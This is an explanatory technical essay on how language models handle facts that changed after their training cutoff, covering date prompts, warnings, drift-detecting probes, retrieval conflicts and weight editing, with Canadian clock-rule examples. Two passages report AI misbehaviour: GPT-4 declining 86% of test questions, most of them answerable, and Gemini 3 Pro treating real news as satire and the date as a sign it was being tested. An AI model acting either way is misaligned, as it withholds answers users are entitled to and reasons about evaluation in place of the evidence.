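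Access to the date and live search results doesn't always convince a model that they are real. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before its answers. The model had the correct date in its prompt and real news reports from a search, but in its reasoning it described the reports as satire or an alternate reality and treated the date as further evidence that somebody was testing it. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main harm was wasted time and computation. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports similar behavior when its author had the model edit a non-fiction newsletter about 2025.

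A model can also wrongly describe a date covered by its training data as being in the future. Van Adrichem's team cites a September 2025 post by the programmer Simon Willison about a Google model with a documented cutoff of June 2025. When asked for the main events of December 2024, the model replied that the date was in the future.

These are anecdotes, almost all about one company's models from 2025, and they don't show how often the problem occurs. They fit the finding that stating the date changes only some of a model's behaviour, although that study did not test Gemini. One plausible remedy, suggested in a reader's comment under the February post, is to teach the model in training that its knowledge will be months old and that search results will contain surprises. An operator could put the same explanation next to the date in the prompt. Developers can also correct individual products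 quickly. Google's AI search answers at one point denied that it was 2025, and Search Engine World's *According to Google AI* (2025) noted by 30 May that this had stopped.

### What a date cannot supply

In the ministry example, telling the model the date can at best change its answer from "Adams" to "Brown". That is an improvement, and it would count as one in a test against the facts at the model's cutoff, but a user who needs to write to the minister still gets the wrong name. Clark took office after the training data ended, so the model could give that name only by a lucky guess, however the date is worded.

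The same holds for Vancouver. A model whose data ends in December 2025 will most likely still give 10:00 for January 2027, whether or not the prompt includes today's date. If the data runs to the summer of 2026, it contains both rules, and adding today's date to the prompt might change the answer to 11:00. But the user's question already contains a date, and that date should decide which rule applies, rather than today's.

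A maintainer can tell which situation applies by asking the question with and without a date. If the newer value appears only with the date, the model holds it, and a date in the prompt may be enough for questions worded like the test. If the older value appears both times, the model either lacks the newer one or doesn't respond to the date. The maintainer then has to supply the newer value through a live source, an edit to the weights or further training on new documents.

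## Saying that an answer may be out of date

If a model still gives 10:00 for Vancouver in January 2027, a warning beside the answer can at least prompt the reader to check it. The operator has to decide which answers need a warning and how to word it.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

The obvious rule is to warn when the model's uncertainty is high. Software can estimate this uncertainty from the entropy of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many words. A related measure, semantic entropy, is based on how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times.

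Both methods look for uncertainty, which outdated answers often don't show. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues measured this in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, using questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and company owners. In some wrong answers, the model named someone who had left the post long ago, and the post had changed hands again since the training cutoff. When the researchers flagged only answers above the 80th percentile for entropy, they missed 55% of these. Almost a third of these wrong answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

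### Predicting how long a fact lasts

An older idea is to estimate how long facts of that kind usually last, regardless of the model's confidence. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small language model to predict a fact's duration from its wording. They trained it on dated Wikidata records and on news reports that mention durations, such as a goalkeeper's 12-month contract. On facts from real search queries, 65% of the predictions fell within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average.

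They then used the prediction to reduce a model's confidence in its answer. If *c* is the original confidence and the model's data is *m* years old, the adjusted confidence is *c* × P(*D* ≥ *m*), where *D* is the predicted duration. For example, 90% confidence drops to 36% if a fact of that kind has a 40% chance of lasting *m* years.

Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions, of which 157 had new answers by 2021. Google's T5 model, trained on answers from 2018, got 36.0% right when judged against the 2018 answers but only 17.4% against the 2021 answers. The adjustment halved the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.265 to 0.131. However, lowering the confidence of every answer by the same amount would have achieved nearly two-thirds of that reduction. The adjusted scores were also no better than the original ones at separating right answers from wrong ones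 (AUROC 0.765, compared with 0.766). The method therefore made the model more appropriately cautious overall but gave little help in choosing which answers to mark as possibly out of date.

It also doesn't account for when the current value began, so it gives the same estimate for a minister three years into a four-year term as for one appointed yesterday. It would probably have failed for Vancouver too, because decades of twice-yearly clock changes gave no reason to warn anyone in 2026.

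### A signal inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a better signal in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They wrote 3,511 questions about their 1,342 facts, each asking who held a position in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They call a fact drifted if the position had a different holder in April 2026 than at the model's cutoff. They sort answers into five categories.

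| Category | Has the fact drifted? | Whom the model names | Example from Llama-2 (cutoff September 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney at the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone whose term ended before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone whose term ended before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (correct: Luis Enrique) |
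| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the fact's recorded history | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (correct: Jelavić) |

In the ministry example, where Clark replaced Brown after the cutoff, "Adams" would be stale recall, "Brown" obsolete-current and "Davis" a confabulation.

The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, for each of the six models to predict whether a fact had drifted. The probe takes the activations at one layer as the model produces the first word of its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. It predicts drift if the total is above zero. The researchers trained each probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all the questions about one fact in the same group so that a probe couldn't score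 well by memorising facts.

Most questions about drifted facts concern years after the cutoff, so a probe could still score well by learning only that "2026" usually means drift. To prevent this, the researchers trained and tested the probes only on years after each model's cutoff, which reduced the AUROC from 0.94–0.98 to 0.80–0.93. On the same questions, methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56, close to chance. Some of these methods also read activations, but for signs of truth or uncertainty, and removing those signs barely affected the drift probe.

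The probe probably picks up signs that a change was likely, since the weights can't record events that happened after the training data ended. One such sign is frequent past changes, but a score based only on how often each fact had changed before the cutoff did worse than the probe. On the 92% of questions where that score could be calculated, its AUROC was 0.709, compared with 0.905 for the probe.

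Part of the signal may come from how Wikidata is updated. Volunteers probably update entries for well-known organisations sooner, and an entry that nobody has updated looks like a fact that hasn't changed. A further experiment makes it unlikely that fame alone explains the result. The researchers asked two models the same questions about facts that changed between their cutoffs, and the model with the earlier cutoff received the higher drift score at least 97.5% of the time. But they trained the two probes on different labels, so the experiment can't separate differences between the models from differences between the probes.

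The team also extended the data to 18 kinds of fact. When they trained a probe on 17 kinds and tested it on the remaining one, the average AUROC was 0.82. Probes trained on only the original four kinds averaged 0.785 on the other 14. All the answers are people, organisations or titles, so the results may not hold for clock rules or tax rates.

### What the probe finds, and what it misses

An operator could use the probe's score to decide which answers to mark or look up. The researchers simulated looking up 20% of the questions, using different methods to choose them.

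| How the questions were chosen | Share of stale facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| A probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |
| Entropy of the answer's first token | 45% |
| How often the fact had changed before | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

First-token entropy did surprisingly well, given that it was close to chance in the main test. A second simulation counted only errors where the model named a real past or present holder. The probe found 66% of these errors, and the best of nine rival methods found 34%. The probe led in both simulations, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

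Practical limits are more serious. The six models are small and old by current standards, with 2 to 9 billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The method needs access to activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have, so for most commercial models only the developer could use it. Training a probe also requires examples of facts that changed after the cutoff, and hardly any exist for a newly trained model. Knowing the exact cutoff matters less. On the 18 kinds of fact, knowing it only to within a year either way reduced the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.84.

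The probe's success need not conflict with the near-chance performance of Hossain and colleagues' detector, which was built for a different problem, where a model holds both an old fact and a newer one. In the ministry example, the drift probe should react because Clark replaced Brown after the cutoff. The other detector should react if the model answers Adams instead of Brown, even though it learned both names.

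Drift depends on the fact and the cutoff date, so a probe can learn from similar posts. A model's preference between two names it knows seems to be much more specific to that model and fact. Such conflicts also made up only 2% to 7% of the test records, which left few examples to learn from. Even at its most permissive setting, the detector found only 3% to 23% of them. The two studies used different models and took activations from different points in the text, so their scores don't show which detector is better designed.

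A maintainer who relied on the drift probe would therefore miss many old answers. The probe gives anachronisms a negative score on average, because the facts they concern haven't changed since the cutoff. Across all the questions, the six models produced 1,903 anachronisms and 850 outdated answers about drifted facts.

The models also gave 2,139 answers about drifted facts that matched nobody on record, though gaps in the records may explain some of them. Warning that "this may have changed" would be misleading for these answers, which were probably never true. A second probe, trained to separate stale recall from confabulation, reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. With both probes, an operator could warn readers when an answer may be out of date and withhold answers that appear to be made up.

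### Four wordings for one question

Suppose a user asks a model the earlier Vancouver question, about 18:00 UTC on 15 January 2027. The model's training data ends in January 2026, and it has no live source.

| Type of warning | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "10:00. My training data ends in January 2026, so this may be out of date." |
| As-of date | "10:00, under British Columbia's clock rules as of January 2026." |
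| Named next change | "10:00 under the current rules. A 2019 law would keep British Columbia on summer time all year once the government brings it into force. If it has done so, the answer is 11:00." |
| Abstention | "I can't confirm which clock rule will apply in January 2027. The provincial government's time zone page will have it." |

The blanket disclaimer is true but gives the reader nothing specific to check. It would be just as true if it were attached to the answer for July 2027, which is correct under both rules, or to a statement of water's boiling point.

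An as-of date limits what the answer claims, so the answer stays true after the law changes. A reader who remembers hearing about new clock rules in March can also see that the answer is older than the news. But someone has to have checked that the information was current on that date. The publisher of the official copy of the *Interpretation Act* has done this, so the copy can carry an as-of date. A model's training cutoff doesn't show that any individual fact was current on that date. If a model with data to June 2026 still gave 10:00 and added "as of June 2026", the reply would be false, and the date would make it more convincing. An as-of date is safest when it comes from a live source or a dated record. When the value comes from the weights, "according to training data that ends in January 2026" is more accurate.

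Naming the next change is the most useful option here, because the reader gets both possible answers and knows which event decides between them. A model whose data ended in January 2026 could have written this reply, because the 2019 Act was already public. For a minister, the equivalent would be the date of the next scheduled election. As with the expiry date on the leap-second list, the reader then knows when to check again. But this works only for changes that somebody can foresee. A model trained in January could at most have mentioned that Manitoba might change its clock rule. A model could also invent a pending law, which would be worse than giving no warning.

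A model that declines to answer avoids giving wrong answers but also withholds correct ones. Zhang and Choi put their 322 questions to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and it declined to answer 86% of them, including 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. GPT-4 would not have answered all the unchanged ones correctly, but declining nearly everything is hardly better than a blanket disclaimer. More recent models can decline too rarely. In the test on German law, ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer.

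For most questions, a model should probably name the next change if there is reliable evidence of one, and otherwise give the date of its information and say where to check it. Declining to answer makes sense when a wrong answer could do serious harm and the reader can easily reach the right source.

### What developers publish and instruct

Anthropic publishes two dates for each of its Claude models, the training data cutoff and the "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The dates can differ, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 for both. Anthropic released that model on 9 June 2026, three months after British Columbia's new rule took effect, and has promised not to retire it before June 2027. The model could therefore be in use throughout the first winter in which the old rule gives the wrong time. Its successor has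 data up to June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, lists each model's cutoff and gives a blanket warning that answers about later events may be inaccurate. The warning appears on that page rather than in every reply.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives more detailed instructions. When a user asks about something like a current office-holder, the model should give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. It should mention the cutoff only when relevant, but should also warn the user wherever its knowledge could be superseded. These two rules are hard to reconcile for institutional facts, because an authority could change nearly all of them. Read literally, the broader rule would put a warning on almost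 every answer about such facts.

The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) also contains a correction written by hand. The model's cutoff is the end of May 2026, but in June Anthropic suspended access to two other models because of US export controls. The correction gives the dates of the suspension, states that the model knows about it only from this text, and adds that things may have changed since. The correction is undated, so its text doesn't show how old it is.

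The same prompt also names an eating-disorder helpline that has closed permanently and directs the model to one that still operates. If the model can't search the web or find the label of a children's over-the-counter medicine, the prompt requires it to refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor rather than give a dose from memory.

These documents record what Anthropic wants, but they don't show how often the models comply. Willison has pointed out that the published prompts leave out blocks the company adds for particular tools, including its guidelines for web search.

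The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among several ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. This instruction is broader than Anthropic's rule about office-holders, and it doesn't solve the problem of outdated answers that a model gives without showing uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as partly a target, not a claim that current models already behave this way.

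### Whether readers act on a warning

The main objection to frequent warnings is that people stop noticing them. There is little evidence from AI products, and most of it concerns general warnings about accuracy. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with no disclaimer, a disclaimer above the text, or one below it in plain or bold type. The disclaimer on passages about AI said that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete". Its placement had no statistically significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. Some people took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the passage more.

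The study can't establish that people learn to ignore disclaimers, because it didn't follow them over time. Its measure of influence is also doubtful, because participants who saw no disclaimer rated a disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, almost as high as the 3.26 from those who saw one at the top.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which warnings changed awareness more readily than behaviour. Measures that slowed people down made them rely less on the system overall, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered questions with a chatbot's help and could also search the web. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless and others trusted the chatbot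 by default, so a better-worded warning may do little for either group.

One reply to the objection is to warn less often. Suppose 15 of every 100 answers are stale, and an operator puts a warning on only the 20 with the highest drift scores. If the probe does as well as it did in the simulation, nine or ten of those 20 warnings will be justified, whereas a disclaimer on all 100 answers would be justified only 15 times. A reader who checks a marked answer has about an even chance of finding that it is stale, and so has more reason to keep checking.

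With selective warnings, though, five or six stale answers remain among the 80 without a warning, and readers may assume that somebody has checked those 80. An as-of date avoids this problem because every answer about a law or an office-holder can carry one, so none seems safe merely because it is unmarked. Readers might stop noticing the date too, but they could still refer to it when they needed it.

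Making an answer easy to check also helps. The same review describes an experiment in which source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. For the Vancouver question, a link to the province's time zone page would probably help the reader more than another sentence about the limits of language models.

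## Looking facts up and choosing between sources that disagree

A warning leaves the checking to the reader. With retrieval, software does part of the checking before the model answers. But a search usually returns several pages with different dates and publishers, and they may disagree.

Suppose a user asks on 20 September 2026 whether Winnipeg's clocks will go back on 1 November. Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, had announced three days earlier that they would not, but the time zone data then installed on computers still included the change.

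### From the question to a dated answer

A lookup has six steps, and a mistake at any of them can produce an outdated answer.

1. **Decide whether to look.** The simplest rule goes by the kind of fact: look up anything an authority could have changed since the training cutoff, such as a clock rule, an office-holder or a fee. An operator with access to a model's activations could use a drift score instead.
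2. **Put the date in the query.** "Manitoba time change November 2026" will probably find recent pages. "When do clocks go back in Winnipeg" matches decades of pages about the old rule.
3. **Fetch whole pages.** Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, found that the short extracts on Google's results page often leave out what a reader needs to settle a disagreement. For "When did Toyota first come?", the extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these were dates for different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car.
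4. **Note each page's date and publisher.** The date that matters is the one up to which the content holds, which can be much earlier than the date of the visit.
5. **Reconcile the pages.** Some disagreements disappear at this point. Manitoba's government calls the new arrangement both "permanent daylight saving time" and "Manitoba Standard Time", so one page can have the province on daylight time and another on standard time when both mean UTC−5. Comparing offsets avoids the confusion.
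6. **Answer with an as-of date and a link.** The date should be that of the evidence. A search on 20 September that finds only a page from March supports an answer as of March.

### Web search, dataset or code library

Web search is the fastest way to find a new decision. For example, mySteinbach published *Manitoba will move to permanent daylight saving time*, a local news report with the premier's statement, at 9:49 on the morning of the announcement. But a search can also return old articles, failed bills and junk.

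A maintained dataset such as the time zone database is slower to update, but people have reviewed it, and it gives a rule for every date. A code library uses such a dataset to convert times. Letting a model call the library instead of working out the time itself is a good idea because it removes arithmetic errors. The result is still wrong if the library's data is out of date, and it may look more trustworthy because a program calculated it.

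A developer checking a library first has to find out which copy of the time zone data it reads. Python's zoneinfo module normally uses the operating system's copy, and uses the separate tzdata package only if there is no system copy. Updating the package on a computer that has a system copy may therefore change nothing. The package stores its release name in `IANA_VERSION`. The developer can then compare the release with the latest one from IANA, and convert a time whose result has recently changed. The table shows this conversion for 18:00 UTC on 15 January 2027.

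| Rules used | Vancouver | Edmonton | Winnipeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 2026a (March 2026) | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
| Release 2026b (April 2026) | 11:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
| Release 2026c (July 2026) | 11:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| The law since November 2026 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 |

A version check can show that a copy of the database is out of date, but it can't detect changes in the law that the database itself doesn't yet include. The notes to release 2026c, which IANA published on 8 July, don't mention Manitoba because the province had not yet decided anything.

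The software can still use the release date to decide what to search for. If the installed data dates from 8 July, the query can be "has Manitoba changed its clock rule since July 2026?" The search has to cover only about ten weeks, because the dataset covers the earlier period. If the search finds a change, the program should apply the new offset itself, because the library will go on using the old one. Sending users to another converter isn't a reliable substitute. Notified recommended an outside website to customers while its own scheduling platform lacked the new rules, but that site also depends on a copy of the data, which somebody has to check is current.

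### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A model can give the value from its weights even when the right document is in the prompt. It can also give up a correct value because a document is wrong. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu and colleagues measured both errors. They asked models questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, supplied a relevant document with each, and altered the answer in some of the documents, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly.

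The first two columns of figures below cover questions where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The third covers the reverse. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the document's wrong answer | Took the document's right answer | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% | 39% |
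| Gemini 1.5 | 39% | 49% | 86% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% | 48% |

When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, models kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time. This is encouraging for correcting outdated facts by retrieval, but models that accept documents this readily can also be misled by wrong ones.

The break-even share is how often documents must be right to help accuracy as much as they harm it. It counts only the questions where either the model's memory or the document is right, but not both. If the document is right on a share *d* of these questions, the model without documents is right 1 − *d* of the time. With documents, it is right *a* × *d* + *b* × (1 − *d*) of the time, where *a* is how often it adopts the document's answer when the document is right, and *b* is how often it keeps its own answer when its memory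 is right. Documents improve accuracy when *d* is greater than the break-even share, (1 − *b*) / (1 − *b* + *a*). For GPT-4o this is 0.673 / 1.576, or about 43%.

When a law has changed since the cutoff and the document is the new law, *d* is close to 100%, so retrieval is clearly worthwhile. When the fact hasn't changed and the pages come from anywhere on the web, *d* could easily fall below the threshold. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations behind current ones, so the percentages are out of date, but the calculation works with any model's rates.

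Wu and colleagues also found that models were less likely to adopt an altered value the further it was from the truth. This is sensible for drug doses, but it can lead a model to reject a real change to an institutional fact because the new value looks like a mistake. Vietnam went from 63 provinces to 34 in July 2025, so a document giving the new number contradicts earlier sources. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have shown an extreme form of this problem when its reasoning described real news reports as satire.

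### When an old document contradicts a new one

A test of whether a model can use current documents needs official answers that are kept up to date. In *FreshLLMs* (2023), Vu and colleagues introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, some of which have answers that change often, and committed to updating the answers regularly. They also put search results in the prompt in date order, with the newest last. FreshQA scores should be reported with a date, since scores from different months are based on different official answers. Many later tests have built on FreshQA.

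Ouyang and colleagues built a much larger test, *HoH* (2025), to isolate the harm that outdated pages do. It has 96,124 questions, 219,463 documents, and a mock search engine that holds both current and historical documents. Models that might otherwise have answered "Unsure" became prone to confident wrong answers when they encountered outdated information. An outdated page can therefore be worse than no page, because the model may make an error the reader can't see instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

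Cattan and colleagues collected about nine real Google results for each of 458 questions from FreshQA and other question sets. Two annotators independently classified any disagreement among the results and discussed their differences, and then a third reviewed the outcome. In 62 cases, the results disagreed because some were out of date. Only five cases involved false information. The researchers chose the questions to produce disagreements, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is in ordinary searches.

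They then judged whether models handled each disagreement appropriately. When sources disagree because some are outdated, an appropriate answer gives the newest value and identifies any others it mentions as older. The table shows the share of appropriate answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, in its reasoning mode.

| Relation between the search results | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that names the relation |
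|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 90% |
| Different but compatible answers | 83% | 95% |
| Some results outdated or false | 74% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36% | 88% |

Telling a model what kind of disagreement it faced helped a great deal with matters of opinion, but not much with outdated pages, where the six-point gain amounts to about four answers. That gain could also be noise, because another language model graded the answers, and its grades differed from those of human judges on 11 of 100 examples. An operator also can't rely on a model to identify the kind of disagreement first, since the best of the five models tested on that task got 65% right.

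When a question had a single correct answer, the models included it in 86% to 94% of their replies, across all the models and prompts. But when pages were outdated, the models often presented the answer poorly, wording it as uncertain or listing several values as if the sources disagreed. For example, one reply to a question about how many people had visited the International Space Station gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources had "over 260". A better reply gave 279 as of March 2024 and labelled the lower numbers as older.

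The better reply works because it restores each number's valid time, meaning the date the number applies to. Pages that give 258 for 2022 and 279 for 2024 don't contradict each other. A program can therefore find these dates first, and treat the pages as conflicting only if they give different values for the same date. The Winnipeg sources do conflict by this test, since they all concern 1 November 2026.

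### Winnipeg on 20 September 2026

The law in force is the natural place to start. *The Official Time Act* (Legislative Assembly of Manitoba, 1987) ends daylight saving time at 2:00 on the first Sunday in November, which was November 1 in 2026. A reader who consulted only the Act would answer that the clocks go back on that date.

The online copy of the Act, current to 9 March 2026, also lists the Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's *The Official Time Amendment Act* (2023) as "not yet proclaimed". This amendment would put the province at UTC−5 all year. It received assent on 30 May 2023 but takes effect only "on a day to be fixed by proclamation". The Manitoba government (2022) had introduced it so that the province could act if neighbouring jurisdictions passed similar laws and most Manitobans agreed. The government could therefore make the change without another vote in the legislature.

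This makes the premier's announcement stronger evidence than an ordinary political promise. Kinew led the government that could issue the proclamation, and his statement of 17 September was specific: "this November, your clocks won't be changing". It was still only an announcement, and Lebanon's prime minister had reversed a similar one within four days in 2023. The best reply on 20 September was therefore something like this:

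> Manitoba's clocks won't go back on 1 November, according to the premier, who announced on 17 September that the province will stay at UTC−5. A 2023 law provides for this but needs a proclamation, and I found none as of 20 September. Some calendars and phones may still show the old time.

The last two sentences cover what remains to be done and why a phone might show a different time. The reply also separates the passing of the law from its taking effect, which matters here because the events came in an unusual order, with the law passing more than three years before the announcement. "Manitoba has passed a law to end clock changes" was true on 20 September 2026, but it was also true in the autumns of 2023, 2024 and 2025, when the clocks still went back.

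The caveat soon became unnecessary, because Kinew signed the proclamation on 25 September. The Canadian Press' *Manitoba premier says time changes are officially over with proclamation signing* (2026) reported the signing that day. From then on, the reply could have been a plain "no" with a link to the proclamation.

Other sources would have misled a program that searched less carefully. In May, Parenti (2026) forecast in *Manitoba DST survey underway* that clocks would probably go back in November as scheduled, because the province's survey would run to the end of August and the legislature wouldn't sit until 29 September. Parenti follows these laws closely and the forecast was sensible, but the 2023 Act allowed the government to act without waiting for the legislature.

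The legislature's own website also carries a bill that a program could mistake for current law. The Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's *The Official Time Amendment Act, 2025* (2025) would have started the change on 14 March 2027, after one more winter on the old time. Its title is nearly the same as the 2023 Act's and its year is later, so a program that picks the newest document on an official site would choose it. The space for the bill's date of assent is blank.

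Counting sources would also have given the wrong answer. According to the model's memory, the time zone data, the Act in force and Parenti's forecast, the clocks would go back. The reports that the clocks would not go back, including the CBC News story that The Weather Network republished, all came from one news release.

### An order of authority

These cases suggest a ranking of sources for institutional facts, from strongest to weakest:

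1. The instrument that makes the change, such as a proclamation, order or regulation, read together with its start date.
2. The official consolidated text of the law, up to its as-of date.
3. A statement from the office that has the power to make the change.
4. A maintained dataset that cites its sources.
5. A news report or message that names its source.
6. A page with no date, author or source.

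The time zone database comes fourth, although it is often the most convenient source, because it only records what authorities have decided. When it differs from the law, its volunteers usually haven't recorded the change yet or have made an exception on purpose, as with Vancouver's false date.

The ranking needs a rule about age, because a high-ranking text can be older than the change. When a lower-ranking source is newer, the model should search for a newer document of higher rank. If it finds one, it should rely on that document. If not, it should give both the law as it stands and the reported change, as in the Winnipeg reply.

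Alberta's false alarm of 11 June 2026 tests the rule in a case where the newest source was wrong. An employee of the Alberta Electric System Operator reported that the clock change would take effect on 1 September. The report was recent, specific and apparently well informed, but a volunteer who had been reading Alberta's orders regularly replied that he had seen none that did this (IANA, 2026). Under the rule, a maintainer who saw the employee's report should have checked the order itself, which concerned land titles.

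Two weeks later, *Alberta time zone change is now official* (Khan, 2026) passed on the government's list of proclamations, which made the source of the confusion clearer. One Act, the Red Tape Reduction Statutes Amendment Act, had amended both the daylight saving law and the land titles law, but the clock change took effect on 18 June and the land titles sections on 1 September. A reader or a model can therefore find the right Act and still take the wrong date from it by not checking which section the date belongs to.

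| Way of choosing | Winnipeg, 20 September | Alberta, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the newest source | Clocks stay put: right, but with no warning that a step remains | In force from 1 September: wrong |
| Trust only the law in force | Clocks go back: wrong | Not yet in force: right |
| Treat the newest source as a lead and check the law | Clocks expected to stay put, proclamation awaited | No order found, so not yet in force |

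Reading the primary documents was also faster. Parenti (2026) explained that when Alberta's legislature isn't sitting, the lieutenant governor tends to sign orders in batches on Thursday afternoons. He saw the real order late on Thursday 18 June and told the list the next morning, six days before Khan's message.

An outdated official page is a harder case. Anyone who retrieved the March copy of Manitoba's Official Time Act after 25 September would have found the amendment still marked "not yet proclaimed". That copy ranks second and a news report of the signing ranks fifth, so rank alone would favour the old copy. The rule about age prevents this because the report is newer and refers to the proclamation, which ranks first. But the rule works only if the program detects that the copy is current to 9 March. A saved copy without that date would be very hard to recognise as old.

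The ranking sometimes gives a poor answer. In Lebanon in March 2023, the prime minister's statement about the clock change outranked any report that people were ignoring it, but a user there needed to know that two times were in use. When credible reports say that people are openly defying a rule, the answer should include both the rule and what people are doing.

### Believing whatever the search returns

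An operator who has seen a model ignore good documents may tell it to always trust search results. That makes the model more likely to give up correct answers for wrong ones, as GPT-4o often did in *ClashEval*.

Such a model might accept People's Pharmacy's *What Time Is It Now In Winnipeg* (2026), a page on the Winnipeg question. Citing the government of Manitoba, the page reports that the province has deferred its permanent time change and that daylight time will last until the first Sunday in November. But the text was probably produced to attract searches, since the page's title, a common search phrase, appears in one sentence where the city's name belongs. A program that ranks pages by similarity to the user's question might well put this page first, because it matches the question better than any statute does.

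Because an authority decides an institutional fact, a better check is whether a page helps the reader establish who decided it, by what instrument and from what date. The premier's announcement shows who decided and gives the practical date, and the 2023 Act supplies the rest of the legal route. The People's Pharmacy page mentions a deferral but gives no date or document for it. A program could treat such claims as leads and refuse to answer from them alone.

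Several cheaper precautions also help:

- **Trace reports to their origin.** mySteinbach and CBC News give the same survey results, with 92% of respondents against clock changes and 58% for permanent daylight time, because both drew on the same release. They count as one source.
- **Use only the main text.** The Weather Network's page on Manitoba's decision also links to a story headed "It's almost time to 'fall back'". Software that copies the whole page into the prompt adds a contradiction that the article doesn't contain.
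- **Ask for an explanation of any change.** If a page gives a different value from the model's memory, a further search should find the decision that changed it. If it finds none, the page may simply be wrong.

Operators should test these precautions with wrong pages, to see how many the model accepts, and with correct pages, to see how many it rejects. A model that rejected every document would pass the first test but be useless for keeping facts current. A model can resist wrong pages without rejecting more correct ones. Claude Opus and GPT-4o both adopted the document's answer 90% of the time when it was right, but Claude Opus adopted wrong answers about half as often.

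## Changing single facts in a model's weights

Retrieval leaves the old value in the weights, so the model can still give it when the lookup fails or doesn't run. Knowledge editing changes the weights, which only the developer can do for most commercial models.

Most editing methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In the ministry example, the subject is the ministry, the relation is "is headed by" and the object is Brown. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces Brown with Clark.

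Researchers judge edits by three criteria. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) defines them formally. The table applies the criteria to an edit that changes Vancouver's winter offset to UTC−7.

| Criterion | Requirement | Test question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The model gives the new answer | What is Vancouver's UTC offset in winter? | UTC−7 |
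| Generality | It also does so when the question is reworded | How many hours behind UTC is Vancouver in January? | Seven |
| Locality | Its answers to other questions stay as they were | What is Seattle's UTC offset in winter? | UTC−8 |

The locality question is hard here because Seattle used to share Vancouver's answer. A question about the capital of Peru would be much easier. None of the three questions is about Vancouver in January 2025, when the old value was correct.

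### Where a model keeps a fact

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find which parts supply a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. They then added random noise to the tokens of the landmark's name, which made "Seattle" less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with the saved activations restored at one place and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

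Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a middle layer's activations at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

A feed-forward part has two matrices. The first helps turn a token's activations into a list of numbers called a key. The second, *W*, multiplies the key to produce another list, called the value, which the model adds to the token's activations. On this view, the ministry's key identifies the ministry, and the value contains what the model has learned about it. An editor can therefore change *W* so that the same key produces a value that leads the model to output "Clark".

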